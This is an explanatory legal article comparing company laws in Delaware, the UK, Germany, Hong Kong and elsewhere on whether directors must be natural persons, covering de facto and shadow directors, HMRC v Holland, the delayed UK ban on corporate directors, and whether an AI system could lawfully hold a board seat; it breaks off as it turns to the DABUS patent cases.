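# Must Company Directors Be Human? Natural-Person Requirements and AI Board Members

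## What is a company director, and what is a natural person?

A company director is a member of a company's board, the body legally responsible for managing or overseeing the company. Many countries and US states let only human beings hold the post. Their statutes usually require a director to be a "natural person" or an "individual", and both terms mean a human being. Many of these rules are older than any AI system that could plausibly do a director's work. In 2014 a Hong Kong investment firm announced that it had given a board seat to an algorithm called VITAL, and several companies have since presented AI systems as board members. The legal effect of such an announcement depends on a few ideas about companies and persons.

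### The company and the people who run it

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who own it. It can own a warehouse, borrow money and go to court in its own name, and it remains the same company even if all its shareholders sell their shares. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations, and different kinds of person hold different bundles. A company, for example, can sign a contract but cannot marry. Because the company's debts are its own, shareholders normally lose no more than they invested if it fails. This is called limited liability. As conditions of limited liability, English law requires the company to register with the state, disclose its directors and the people with significant control over it, and file accounts every year.

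A company cannot think or sign anything by itself, so the law has to specify whose decisions count as the company's. Company law divides that power between shareholders, the board and the officers. Delaware is a useful example because 68% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, were legally based there in 2022, according to the law firm Fasken's *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The “AI Corporation”* (2026).

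Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who manage it, unless the company's founding document gives those powers to someone else. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove any director at any time without giving a reason. They normally need a reason if the company staggers its elections so that only part of the board is elected each year. Shareholders mostly cannot run the business themselves, so an investor who dislikes the company's prices can only vote for different directors.

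Directors decide as a group. By default, a quorum (the minimum number for a valid meeting) is a majority of the directors, and a majority of those present decides. Each director has one vote, although the founding document can give some directors more. To act without a meeting, the board needs every director's consent. A director therefore cannot decide alone unless the board has only one member, which Delaware allows.

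Officers are the senior executives, such as the chief executive and the finance chief. The board normally chooses them, and they answer to it. Many chief executives also sit on the board, but chief executive and director are separate posts, and a person can lose one while keeping the other.

A board can delegate much of its work to officers or to committees of its own members, but some decisions stay with the full board. In Delaware, a committee cannot change the company's bylaws, and it cannot approve or recommend to shareholders the kind of action that the statute requires them to vote on. A merger, for instance, normally needs the full board's approval before the shareholders vote on it. British directors face a more general limit. *The code of directors duties*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, states that directors, as a rule, cannot delegate their powers without being able to take them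 back.

### What a director owes the company

Lawyers commonly divide a director's duties into care and loyalty. The UK's *Companies Act 2006* has a more detailed list of seven. A director owes all of them to the company, not to any shareholder who secured the director's election.

Directors must exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence, and the Act sets a two-part test for this. A court asks what a reasonably diligent person doing that director's job would know and do, then adds any knowledge and experience that particular director has. A director who has never learned to read accounts therefore gets no allowance for that, and an accountant on the board must read them as an accountant would.

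Most of the other duties concern loyalty. A director must act in good faith to promote the success of the company for its shareholders as a whole, taking into account employees, suppliers, the community and the long term. Directors must follow the company's constitution and use their powers only for the purposes for which they were given. They must avoid conflicts of interest and refuse benefits that outsiders offer them because of their position. A director whose own firm hopes to sell the company a van must tell the other directors before the company agrees to buy it.

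The remaining duty, to exercise independent judgment, matters most for AI. The accountants' institute ICAEW explains in *General duties owed to the company* that directors may obtain advice but must use their own judgment on whether to act on it. They may not subordinate their powers to someone else's will.

The company can sue a director who breaches these duties. Depending on the duty, a court can order the director to compensate the company for its loss or hand over a secret profit, and it can sometimes undo the transaction. Under separate legislation, a court can also disqualify the director from running any company for a number of years. Fraud and some other misconduct are crimes for which a director can go to prison. Fasken also mentions consequences that don't require a court, such as a lost job or a ruined reputation.

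All of this works on someone who has money, a career or liberty to lose. In 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari objected to an Argentine plan for companies that AI agents would own and operate, arguing that prison deters a human executive but means nothing to a machine (*The vexed spectre of awarding legal personhood to AI*, Daily Maverick, 2026).

### Persons and things

The law divides the world into persons, which can hold rights and duties, and things, which cannot. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, trace this division back to ancient Rome and distinguish two kinds of person. Human beings are natural persons, whom the law recognises but does not create and cannot dissolve. A company is a person because a legal act made it one, and another legal act, such as a court order, can dissolve it. A court can also look behind a company to the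 people involved. "Legal person" is often used loosely to mean only the company kind, but strictly it covers both.

Everything else is a thing, including things that can move and do harm, such as dogs. If a dog bites a visitor, the visitor's claim is against the owner. Apparent exceptions include temples in India and a river in New Zealand, to which those countries have granted a form of legal personality. Alexander and colleagues argue that the legal person in such cases is really an organisation through which humans act on behalf of the temple or river, which makes it much closer to a company than to a new kind of being.

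Alexander and colleagues surveyed the law on harm, copyright and AI safety and found that as of 2025 it "universally treats AI systems as objects". In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that a machine called DABUS could not be the inventor on a patent application because an inventor must be a natural person. IPWatchdog's *UK Supreme Court Dismisses DABUS as Inventor* (2023) quotes the judgment's finding that DABUS "is not a person at all, let alone a natural person". Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for a robot named Sophia in 2017, but the Law Commission notes that some commentators put this down to publicity. Several US states have passed or considered laws that expressly deny AI personhood, as Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports.

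Alexander and colleagues think the idea that an AI system could someday count as a natural person is at least coherent. They read "natural" as the opposite of "created by legal convention", not of "manufactured", and they tentatively favour recognising some future systems with sufficiently humanlike abilities as natural persons. They would continue to treat the systems of 2025 as things, and they believe most scholars agree. In any case, a company statute that requires a natural person means a human being.

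Even the boldest current proposals would not make the software a person. A Delaware draft law, due before the state legislature in January 2027, provides for a company with an AI manager and no board. The AI would direct the company, but the company would make contracts and own property in its own name. Argentina's bill on automated companies, which was still before the Senate in October 2026, would also give the rights, debts and property to the company, not to the program running it, as the business newspaper iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains.

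### Three questions that news reports run together

Lawyers call a company that serves as a director of another company a corporate director. For example, a management company might hold a seat on the board of each business it looks after and send an employee to the meetings. Some legal systems allow corporate directors, but others, including Delaware, do not. Where the law allows them, corporate directors can owe duties and pay damages because they are legal persons.

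An AI system is neither a natural person nor a corporate legal person, so a law that allows companies to be directors does not settle whether an AI system may be one. Nobody can sue an AI system, and it owns nothing from which it could pay damages. A rule that every director must be a natural person excludes both companies and AI systems. Requiring only that a director be some kind of legal person would admit companies but still exclude AI systems.

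An AI system may generally advise a board. Directors have always taken advice, and neither the British duties nor the Delaware rules on boards forbid them to get it from software, but they must decide for themselves what the advice is worth. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, its employees and carefully selected experts. The statute describes an outside expert as a "person". On that wording, a report that came directly from an AI system would not count as an expert's opinion, though an officer who checked the same report and presented it to the board might bring it within the protection.

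An AI system that headlines call a "board member" may only advise. Whether it has a vote that legally counts is better evidence of its role than the title in a press release.

### People at the edge of the board

The law has long dealt with people who take part in a board's work without being properly appointed directors. One example is a board observer, who attends meetings but has no vote and none of a director's legal duties. A typical observer is a venture fund analyst who listens to the discussion and reports back to the fund. The right to send an observer usually comes from a contract, such as an investment agreement.

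A de facto director acts as a director without a valid appointment. An example is a founder's brother who was never appointed but negotiates for the board, hires the senior managers and is the only signatory on the bank account. Under British law, whether he counts as a director depends on what he does. The Companies Act definition of a director includes "any person occupying the position of director, by whatever name called" (quoted in Company Record's *Shadow Directors and the People the Register Doesn't Name*). According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the courts' test is whether the person took on responsibilities that only a director could perform, and honestly believing that they were not acting as a director is no defence. De facto directors have the same duties and liabilities as appointed ones, and courts can disqualify them too, according to ICAEW's *Dangers of acting as a de facto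 or shadow director*.

A shadow director gives instructions to a company's directors without sitting on the board. For example, a majority owner with no board seat might email instructions before each meeting, which the directors always carry out. Under *A company's directors*, part of the Companies Act, the directors must be "accustomed to act" on the person's instructions, and giving professional advice alone does not make someone a shadow director. Witney, in a London School of Economics paper, considers it "actually quite hard" to become one, because it is not enough that directors ask an outsider for advice. Since 2015, directors' general duties have applied to shadow directors to the extent that they can apply.

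Influence alone does not make someone a director. After the British charity Kids Company collapsed, the Insolvency Service alleged that the charity's chief executive, Camila Batmanghelidjh, had acted as a de facto or shadow director, though she was not formally a director. ICAEW's *Shadow directors must face up to risks* reports that the Insolvency Service sought a ban of up to six years. The High Court dismissed the case in 2021 and held that she had not been a de facto director.

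The current British definitions of de facto and shadow directors both apply only to a "person". An AI system whose recommendations a board always follows therefore does not meet either definition, though a human who controlled its recommendations might.

### One small company

For example, a company that makes bicycle locks might have forty shareholders. At the annual meeting they elect five directors, all human. The directors appoint a chief executive, Dana, who runs the business and attends board meetings but is not a member of the board. The company also subscribes to an AI system, which reads the sales figures and supplier contracts and writes a monthly analysis for the directors.

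In March the analysis recommends closing one of the two workshops. Four directors come to the meeting, three vote in favour, and Dana closes the workshop. The company made that decision through its board, and Dana carried it out as an officer. The AI system holds no post. In law it is something the company uses, like the lathes and the delivery van. If the closure is a disaster, and the directors never asked what figures the recommendation was based on, the company may have a claim against them for lack of care. It has no claim against the software, though it might have one against the supplier.

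Others may also take part in the board's work or influence it. The bank that lent the company money sends a board observer to listen. An investment company that held one of the five seats, in a country that permits this, would be a corporate director. Dana's predecessor retired years ago but still negotiates for the board and signs for the bank account, and is probably a de facto director. The largest shareholder holds no office but telephones before every meeting with instructions that the directors always follow, and is therefore a shadow director.

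Now suppose that for a year the five adopt all of the AI system's recommendations without discussion, and that it begins to appear in the minutes as "the sixth director". The company still has only the same five human directors, who now risk breaching their duty to exercise independent judgment.

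## Which company laws require human directors, and what exactly do they say?

If the bicycle-lock company were a Delaware corporation, its shareholders could not make the AI system a sixth director even if all forty voted for it. Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code requires a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". Because the requirement applies to each member, companies and software cannot fill any seat, however many humans sit in the others. Business Law Today, a magazine for American business lawyers, discussed the VITAL announcement of 2014 and concluded that appointing an AI program to a Delaware corporation's board would be "impermissible".

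The statute also gives a corporation no obvious way to opt out. Section 141(b) allows a corporation to raise the quorum, require more than a majority vote, and prescribe "other qualifications for directors", such as owning shares. It includes no similar permission to change the natural-person requirement, and "other" most naturally means additional. Board committees consist of directors, so their members must be human as well.

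Two neighbouring provisions are looser. Section 141(a) lets the founding document transfer the board's powers to a "person or persons", without the word "natural". A company could arguably qualify, but software could not because it is not a legal person. Section 141(j) lets nonstock corporations, which have members instead of shareholders and are often charities or clubs, arrange their management "in a manner different from that provided in this section". That wording looks broad enough to let them drop the requirement for human directors, although whoever took over the board's powers would still need to be legally capable of holding them.

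### The Model Act and the word "individual"

Many other US states base their company law on the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that an American Bar Association committee maintains and legislatures adopt with their own changes. Open Casebook's *Corporations* (2025), a law school textbook, covers only Delaware and the Model Act. It describes Delaware's law as more developed than other states' because Delaware's courts hear more cases.

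According to UpCounsel's *Model Business Corporation Act*, a commercial summary of the 2006 version, the Model Act requires a board to have one or more "individuals", rather than using Delaware's phrase "natural person". The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 8.03* similarly requires "1 or more individuals", and by default at least three if the corporation has three or more shareholders. American lawyers treat the two phrases as one rule. Daeenabi, in a Hastings Law Journal note, writes that US corporate laws require a board of humans, and calls this the natural person requirement.

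The Government of Canada's *Canada Business Corporations Act* (1985), in the text current to June 2026, defines an individual as "a natural person". This definition prevents the word from being stretched to cover a sufficiently independent machine, as its vaguer everyday meaning might allow. In Australia, only an individual aged at least 18 may become a director (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), and Australian guides read "individual" the same way. ACC's *Directors' Duties in Australia* (2025), a handbook for company lawyers, explains the word as a natural person. *Who can be a director*, from AICD, the country's institute of company directors, explains it as "not a body corporate", meaning not a company or similar entity.

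These two explanations are not quite equivalent. An AI system is not a body corporate, so it would pass a test that excluded only companies, but it fails the natural-person requirement because it is not a human being.

### Countries where every director must be human

Germany, Australia, Canada, Singapore, India, Japan and Kazakhstan all require directors to be human, at least for ordinary companies. Some of their statutes state who may be a director, while others only list who may not, which makes it harder to work out how they apply to software.

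Germany has the positive kind of rule, with separate provisions for its two main types of company. In the German Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, the Stock Corporation Act, which governs the larger type, allows only a natural person with unrestricted legal capacity to sit on the management board. Legal capacity is the ability to make binding legal transactions, which children, for example, do not fully have. For the GmbH, the private limited company that most smaller German businesses use, *§ 6 Directors* also requires a natural person of full legal capacity. Larger German companies also have a supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the management board, and its members must be natural persons too.

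Singapore's law says "No person other than a natural person" may be a director, and requires directors to be at least 18 and of full legal capacity, according to the text reproduced in LawPlayer's *§ 145 — Directors*. DLA Piper's *Who can be a director?* (2024) summarises the section in the same terms. India's Companies Act of 2013 also requires human directors, by requiring a board that consists of individuals.

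Kazakhstan's rule has had the most publicity, because Samruk-Kazyna, the state investment fund, announced in 2025 that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as an independent director. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, quotes article 54(1) of the country's law on joint-stock companies: "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person." Ospanov, a lawyer in the region, found nothing in the fund's special statute that sets a different rule for its directors.

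Section 105 of Canada's Act, in the version in force since 2018, lists the persons who cannot be directors, including "a person who is not an individual". Read literally, this disqualifies companies but not AI systems, because the Act defines "person" as an individual, a partnership, an association, a body corporate or a personal representative such as an executor, and an AI system is none of these. The Act instead excludes AI systems through its definition of a director, which is "a person occupying the position of director by whatever name called".

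Japan's Companies Act is even less explicit about requiring human directors. It bars legal entities, such as companies, from being directors, which only implies that directors must be human. This ban also does not expressly cover software. But under the same Act, a director's relationship with the company follows the rules on mandate, a type of contract in which one party agrees to handle another's affairs. An AI system cannot be a party to a contract, so it cannot accept the post.

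All of these laws exclude AI systems from being directors in 2026, but they would apply differently if a legislature made some AI systems legal persons. In Delaware, Germany or Kazakhstan, such a system would still be ineligible because it would not be a *natural* person. In Canada, it might first have to fit the Act's definition of a person, and if it did, the Act would disqualify it for not being an individual. In Japan, the answer might depend on whether its new status made it a legal entity.

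### Details that only fit a human

The natural-person requirement is rarely the only provision that assumes a human director. German law has several others. A stock corporation's business letters must name every member of the management board, with the family name and at least one first name written out in full. A conviction for certain offences, such as delaying an insolvency filing, bars a person from the board for five years, not counting time spent in detention. Some large listed companies must have at least one woman and one man on the management board if it has more than three members.

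In Australia, a director must give signed consent before being appointed, and a company must have at least one director who ordinarily lives in the country, or two if it is a public company. The company must also report personal details of each new director to the regulator. The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) gives date of birth as an example. In Kazakhstan, a board member may not delegate the role. Ospanov thinks this rule is awkward for an AI system that needs people to upload its documents and sign its ballots.

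None of these provisions was aimed at machines, but their wording affects how hard the law would be to change. Daeenabi, who wants American corporations to be free to choose AI directors, calls the necessary amendment legally "quite simple to implement". That is plausible for a statute like Delaware's, where the requirement is a few words in one subsection. It is much less plausible for Germany, where a legislature that deleted the word "natural" would still have to decide what a first name, a criminal record or a prison term means for software.

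### Hong Kong, where one human is enough

Some laws require only one human director and allow companies to hold the other seats on the board. The United Kingdom currently has such a rule. Hong Kong, where VITAL's supposed appointment took place, has one for most private companies.

The Hong Kong Government's *Companies Ordinance* (2019) requires an ordinary private company to have "at least one director who is a natural person" and allows its other directors to be companies. A stricter rule, which like Japan's bans any body corporate from being a director, applies to public companies, companies limited by guarantee (a form without shareholders, common among non-profits) and private companies in the same group as a listed company. The stricter rule does not itself use the words "natural person".

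Hong Kong's requirement that private companies have at least one human director took effect on 3 March 2014. Until then, an ordinary private company's board could consist entirely of other companies. The Hong Kong Companies Registry's *Corporate directorship*, an official FAQ on the change, gives its purpose as improving the transparency and accountability of directors. Private companies registered on or after that date needed a human director from the day they were formed. Older ones had six months to appoint one, and dormant companies could wait until they became active again. The announcement about VITAL came in May 2014, within the six months, when an older company could still lawfully have had no human director.

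The grace period did not allow an algorithm to serve as a director. It changed only how many human directors a company needed, and any non-human director still had to be a body corporate, which VITAL was not. The Ordinance's provisions on appointment refer throughout to a "person": the incorporation form names the "persons" who will be the first directors, and a "person" under 18 cannot become one. A firm that appointed one human and one algorithm would meet the requirement for one human director, but it would have only one director.

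If a company has no human director, the Companies Registrar can direct it to appoint one and must give it between one and three months to do so, with a possible extension. The company and every responsible person in it commit an offence only if the company still fails to comply. Each then faces a fine of HK$100,000 and a further HK$2,000 for every day the breach continues.

Requiring one human director guarantees little about who makes the board's decisions, because the rule does not give that director a veto or a casting vote. On a board of one human and four companies, the human could lose every vote and the board would still comply with the Ordinance. The rule does ensure that there is an identifiable person whom a regulator or court can hold to a director's duties, which fits the purpose the Registry gives for it.

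### Companies as directors, and the humans who represent them

A company that serves as a director still needs a human to attend board meetings, read the papers and vote. Legal systems that allow corporate directors need a rule on whether that person is personally responsible for what happens at those meetings.

Under French law, a company may sit on the board of a *société anonyme*, the French form of public company, but on appointment it must name a human as its permanent representative. The representative is subject to the same conditions and obligations as an ordinary director and carries the same civil and criminal liability. The company is liable as well. If it dismisses its representative, it must name a replacement at the same time. The chair of the board must be a natural person.

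In the Netherlands, a company may be a managing director of another company, and it does not have to name a permanent representative. Instead, if the corporate director becomes liable for how it did the job, its own directors at the time the liability arose are liable with it. Only natural persons may hold supervisory posts.

Kazakhstan's general law allows only humans to be directors, but Ospanov notes that legal entities can be directors in the Astana International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own company law.

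Some Singapore companies once had corporate directors. If a company's constitution made a corporation its director before 29 December 1967, section 145(4) now treats that provision as a right for the corporation to appoint a natural person as director. The person appointed holds the office and owes the duties that go with it, whereas in France the corporation itself is the director and a human represents it.

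None of these laws allows software to be a director, because a corporate director must still be a legal person. In France and the Netherlands, a human can also be sued for the corporate director's role on the board, either its permanent representative or its own directors. An AI system has no directors of its own, and a permanent representative would have no legal person to represent.

An AI system could influence a board indirectly in France or the Netherlands, where a company can be a director. The rule about board seats doesn't prevent that company from getting all its opinions from the software, which would be its adviser. In France, a human representative would cast the company's vote and be responsible for it as a director is.

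| Company law | Operative words, or the rule in brief | Can a company be a director? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | "each of whom shall be a natural person" | No |
| Massachusetts, following the Model Act | "1 or more individuals" | No |
| Germany, stock corporation (management board) | "Solely a natural person having legal capacity without any restrictions" | No |
| Germany, GmbH | "Only a natural person of full legal capacity" | No |
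| Australia | "Only an individual who is at least 18" | No |
| Canada, federal | Disqualifies "a person who is not an individual" | No |
| Singapore | "No person other than a natural person" | No |
| India | The board consists of individuals | No |
| Japan | A legal entity may not be a director | No |
| Kazakhstan, general law | "may only be a natural person" | No |
| Hong Kong, public companies and listed groups | "A body corporate must not be appointed" | No |
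| Hong Kong, other private companies | "at least one director who is a natural person" | Yes, alongside a human |
| France, *société anonyme* | A company may sit through a permanent human representative | Yes, but not as chair |
| Netherlands | A company may be a managing director; its own directors share its liability | Yes, but not in a supervisory post |

### Officers

Many of the rules above do not apply to the chief executive, who usually has more influence over a company's daily business than any single director. In the United States, whether the chief executive must be human varies by state.

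Delaware does not require officers to be natural persons. Section 142 leaves their titles, duties and method of selection largely to the bylaws and the board. A corporation must have enough officers to sign certain legal documents and share certificates, and one of them must record shareholder and director meetings. Since the legislature wrote "natural person" into section 141 but not section 142, a court would have some reason to treat the omission as deliberate.

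That argument works better for companies than for AI systems. It suggests that an officer need not be human, but an officer may still have to be a person. Section 142 allows "the same person" to hold several offices, and its terms imply that an officer can resign by written notice and be insured against dishonesty. A management company could meet all of these conditions. The section does not expressly bar software from serving as an officer, but its wording gives little support for the idea.

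The National Law Review quotes Nevada's statute, under which "All officers must be natural persons," and concludes that an AI could not be a company's president there.

California's wording leaves the most room for argument. The National Law Review notes that the Corporations Code section on officers does not expressly require them to be natural persons, and that it allows the same "person" to hold any number of offices. Another section provides that "person" includes a corporation as well as a natural person. California's courts usually read "includes" as introducing examples rather than a complete list. If so, "person" might extend to something that is neither a human nor a corporation, and "perhaps a President AI is a possibility".

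The argument depends heavily on the word "perhaps." Even a court that accepted every earlier step would have to decide what else belongs on a list that begins with humans and corporations. Partnerships and trusts are easy candidates because the law already lets people deal with them as holders of rights and duties. An AI system differs from everything on the list because the law does not treat it this way. The sentence about holding several offices is also weak support, since its purpose is to let one person be both president and secretary, not to define who is eligible.

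Canada's federal Act rules out AI officers by defining an officer as an "individual" whom the company has appointed to a post such as president or treasurer, or any other individual who does similar work. If a company gave all of its treasurer's work to an AI system, the system would not be an officer, and the company might have nobody who owed an officer's duties for that work.

The distinction between directors and officers also makes some national rules stricter than they look beside Delaware's. A German management board runs the company itself, so its members do much of the work of an American chief executive and chief financial officer. German law requires each member to be a natural person, which reserves the top executive posts for humans as well. Delaware's requirement covers only the board, which may direct the business through others. Section 141(b) would not stop human directors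 from giving most of a chief executive's daily work to software. Any limit on this delegation would have to come from their own duties as directors.

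## Does the United Kingdom ban companies from acting as directors?

The United Kingdom does not yet ban companies from acting as directors. Parliament passed a ban in 2015 but let ministers choose when it would start, and they had not started it by August 2026. The official text of the *Companies Act 2006*, up to date to 17 August 2026, shows only part of the ban in force. *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, a reform timetable last revised on 5 August 2026 by Companies House, the UK's company registry, gives no date for the rest. Even if ministers had started the ban on 18 August 2026, companies already serving as directors would have kept their seats until August 2027.

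### One human director is enough

The rule in force is section 155 of the Companies Act: "A company must have at least one director who is a natural person." A private company needs only one director, and a sole director must be human. A public company needs at least two, and the second can be a company. There is no limit on the number of corporate directors, so one human can sit on a board with four companies, as in a Hong Kong private company.

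If a company has no human director, a minister can order it to appoint one and must give it between one and three months. A company that ignores the order commits an offence, and so does every officer responsible. A shadow director counts as an officer for this purpose.

Before section 155, a British company did not need any human directors. The UK Supreme Court traced the history in a tax case, *Holland (Respondent) v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs (Appellant)* (2010). Nineteenth-century company statutes made no provision for corporate directors. In 1907 some shareholders objected when their company made another company its sole manager. The judge dismissed the objection because nothing in the Companies Act 1862 required directors to be individuals. Parliament first mentioned corporate directors in a statute in 1929.

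### HMRC v Holland

The Holland case concerned Michael Holland and his wife Linda, who ran a business that handled the paperwork and taxes of contractors, mostly in information technology. In 1999 they set up a structure of 42 trading companies, all with another company, Paycheck (Directors Services) Ltd, as their sole director. The Hollands were Paycheck's directors.

Each contractor became an employee and a shareholder of one of the trading companies and took part of their pay as dividends. The plan depended on each company making less than £300,000 a year and so qualifying for a lower rate of corporation tax. It failed because tax law treated Mr Holland as controlling all 42 companies and therefore added their profits together. The companies collapsed in October 2004 with about £3.5 million in tax unpaid.

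Software did much of what a board would normally do. Staff entered the contractors' timesheets, and an accounting program calculated each dividend. The only authorisation for the payments was a document the program then produced, which purported to be the minutes of a directors' meeting and carried a copy of Mr Holland's signature on behalf of Paycheck.

HMRC, the UK tax authority, was the only creditor. It wanted Mr Holland to compensate the 42 companies for dividends they could not lawfully afford. He was not formally a director of any of them, so HMRC had to prove that he was a de facto director. It could not argue that he was a shadow director, because the insolvency provision it relied on did not cover shadow directors.

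HMRC lost by three votes to two. Lord Hope, in the majority, held that Mr Holland and Paycheck were separate persons in law. As long as Mr Holland acted entirely within his role as a director of Paycheck, his acts counted as done in that role and did not make him a director of the trading companies. Lord Collins added that, if the court accepted HMRC's argument, the person behind every sole corporate director would become a de facto director of the company it directed, and he thought only Parliament should make that change.

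Lord Walker dissented. In his view, a person who takes all of a company's important decisions and sees that they are carried out is acting as its director. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, he called the majority's approach "the most arid formalism". Lord Clarke agreed with him.

Nobody had accused Mr Holland of dishonesty. The majority accepted that someone in his position could become a de facto director by going beyond the role. Paycheck owed duties to the 42 companies, but a claim against a corporate director can recover only what that director owns.

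Section 155 was not yet law when these events took place. It would have required each of the 42 companies to have a human director, who would have owed duties directly to that company but would not have had to be Mr Holland.

### Why the government wanted a ban

The government objected to corporate directors mainly because they made it hard to find the people in charge. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *UK government to limit use of corporate directors and reform companies registry* (2020), ministers feared that long chains of corporate directors disguised who owned a company and weakened individual accountability. If company A's director is company B, and B's main director is company C, an investigator may have to search several registers, perhaps in several countries, before finding a human.

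BEIS's *Corporate Transparency and Register Reform White Paper* (2022), a statement of plans from the then business ministry, focused on crime. It reported that financial crime experts were concerned that fraudsters appointed overseas corporate directors and hid behind the respectability of a company registered in Britain. Some respondents to the government's consultation also pointed out that British authorities could not easily reach such directors.

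BEIS estimated that about 12,000 corporate directors on UK boards, around a third of the total, were overseas entities or of unknown nationality. This implies roughly 36,000 corporate directors at a time when the UK had 4.4 million active companies. The estimate does not measure how many companies had a corporate director, because one corporate director can sit on many boards, as Paycheck did. It also does not measure how many corporate directors were involved in crime.

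Many corporate directors serve ordinary purposes. Pension schemes, for example, often use a company as trustee, and a firm that provides professional trustees may sit on that company's board. This is one reason the government planned exceptions from the start.

### The ban and its long delay

Section 87 of the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 added sections 156A, 156B and 156C to the Companies Act. The ban is in section 156A, which would allow only a natural person to become a director. An appointment in breach of this rule would be void, and the company making it would commit an offence.

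Section 156B lets ministers make exceptions, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, but every company must still have at least one human director. Under section 156C, corporate directors already in office when the ban starts cease to be directors one year later, unless an exception covers them.

The government has spent much of the time since working out the exceptions to the ban. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it proposed in 2014 to exempt certain types of company, including pension trustees. In 2015 it proposed a simpler exception based on general principles, and in December 2020 it consulted on that approach again. The 2022 white paper largely settled the exception, but the ban still did not start.

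Ministers brought a small part of section 87 into force on 4 March 2024. The *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 (Commencement No. 8) Regulations 2024* (2024) started the section only "for the purpose of bringing into force section 156B". Ministers can now make exceptions to the ban, although the ban itself does not yet apply. This is easy to miss in the official online text, which prints all three sections with a note that they took effect on that date "for specified purposes".

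Parliament had meanwhile amended the ban, which was not yet in force. The *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2023) changed section 156C so that a corporate director would cease to "hold office by virtue of that appointment", rather than cease to "be a director". In its explanatory notes to the *Economic Crime And Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, the government explained that a company would therefore remain liable as a de facto or shadow director if it lost its seat but carried on acting as a director or giving the board instructions.

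The ban may have had some effect without being in force. BEIS noted that several professional service firms, going by impression rather than a count, had come across fewer corporate directors since 2015, and presumed that companies were preparing for the change.

### The expected exception

The exception would let a company remain a director if it met certain conditions. Companies House expects that the company would have to be a UK entity with legal personality, and that all its own directors would have to be human and have verified their identities. The company on whose board it sat would still need at least one human director.

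This would limit a chain of corporate directors to one link. If company B is a director of company A, everyone on B's board would have to be a human with a verified identity. Professional pension trustees could continue on the same terms. An organisation that could not meet the conditions could nominate an individual instead.

The government originally intended to allow overseas companies that met the other conditions, but changed its mind after the consultation. BEIS pointed out that many other countries ban corporate directors altogether. According to its figures, the UK-only condition alone could remove up to a third of corporate directors.

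The exception would make the humans behind a corporate director easier to find, but it would not make them liable as directors of the company it directs. Paycheck had two human directors and could probably have qualified for the exception if they had verified their identities. HMRC knew who Mr Holland was but lost because he was legally separate from Paycheck, and neither the ban nor the expected exception would change that.

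### Identity verification

Under a related reform that has gone ahead, new directors who are individuals have had to verify their identity since 18 November 2025, either with Companies House or through an authorised firm such as an accountant or solicitor. Existing directors had a 12-month transition period, and their deadlines depended on their company's annual confirmation statement, a filing that confirms or updates its details on the register. In total, more than seven million directors and people with significant control of companies had to verify. Companies House planned to start enforcement no earlier than the end of 2026.

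Under section 167M of the Companies Act, an individual who acts as a director without verifying their identity commits an offence, and so does the company if it lets this happen. The director's acts are still valid, so a supplier does not lose a contract because an unverified director signed it.

Verification makes it harder to register an invented person, including an AI system under a human name. It confirms that a director exists and is who they claim to be, but not that the director makes the decisions. A verified director could still approve whatever a program recommends.

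### Could an AI system take one of the other seats?

No single sentence in the Act clearly prevents an AI system from serving as a director alongside a human. Section 155 requires only one human director, and the ban, which was aimed at companies, is not in force. BEIS acknowledged that although people widely believe a non-human director must have legal personality, this "is not explicit in the Companies Act 2006". It promised to put the point beyond doubt.

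The Act's definition of a director does not settle the question either, because it only lists what the word "includes", as California's definition of a person does. But in Holland, Lord Hope noted an earlier judge's holding that the meaning of "director" must come from the words of the Act as a whole. Those words make it very difficult to count software as a director.

When "a person" becomes a director, the company must notify the registrar within 14 days and confirm that the person has consented. The Act lists the details required for two kinds of director. For an individual, they include name, date of birth, nationality and home address. For a company or similar body, or a firm that has legal personality under its own governing law, they include its name and principal office. If the bicycle-lock company were British and tried to register its AI system as a director, it could not truthfully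 complete either set of details.

These rules are about paperwork and only imply that an AI system cannot currently be a director. The inference is strong, because the Act provides no way to register a director that is neither a human nor a legal person. A public company that counted an AI system as its second director would break the rule that it must have two.

Bringing the ban into force would change little for AI systems under current law. Section 156A forbids appointing a "person" who is not a natural person, and the law does not treat an AI system as a person of any kind. The section would matter more if Parliament gave some AI systems legal personality. Under the present rules, such a system might be eligible to serve as a director alongside a human. Section 156A would exclude it unless an exception applied, and the expected exception requires the appointed entity's own board to consist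 of humans.

The ban could matter sooner for companies run by AI systems. If Delaware enacts its draft law for companies with an AI manager and no board, such a company would be a legal person. The Companies Act currently requires an overseas corporate director's name, legal form and governing law, but not the names of the people who run it. A Delaware company run by an AI system could therefore probably become a director of a British company that also had one human director. The ban would prevent this, because the expected exception would not cover a foreign company with no human directors. The exception would still allow a British corporate director whose verified human directors followed an AI system's advice on every vote.

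## What happens in law if a company appoints an AI system as a director anyway?

In Delaware and the United Kingdom, the AI system would almost certainly not become a director. Its votes would not count, some of the board's decisions might be invalid, and the human directors would still owe all their duties. No court has ruled on such an appointment, so the best guides are the company statutes, patent and copyright cases about AI systems, and disputes over boards with too few human members.

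### Could a court read "person" to include an AI system?

The nearest authority comes from patent litigation by Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor on applications in several countries. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against him, reading the word "individual" to exclude AI systems.

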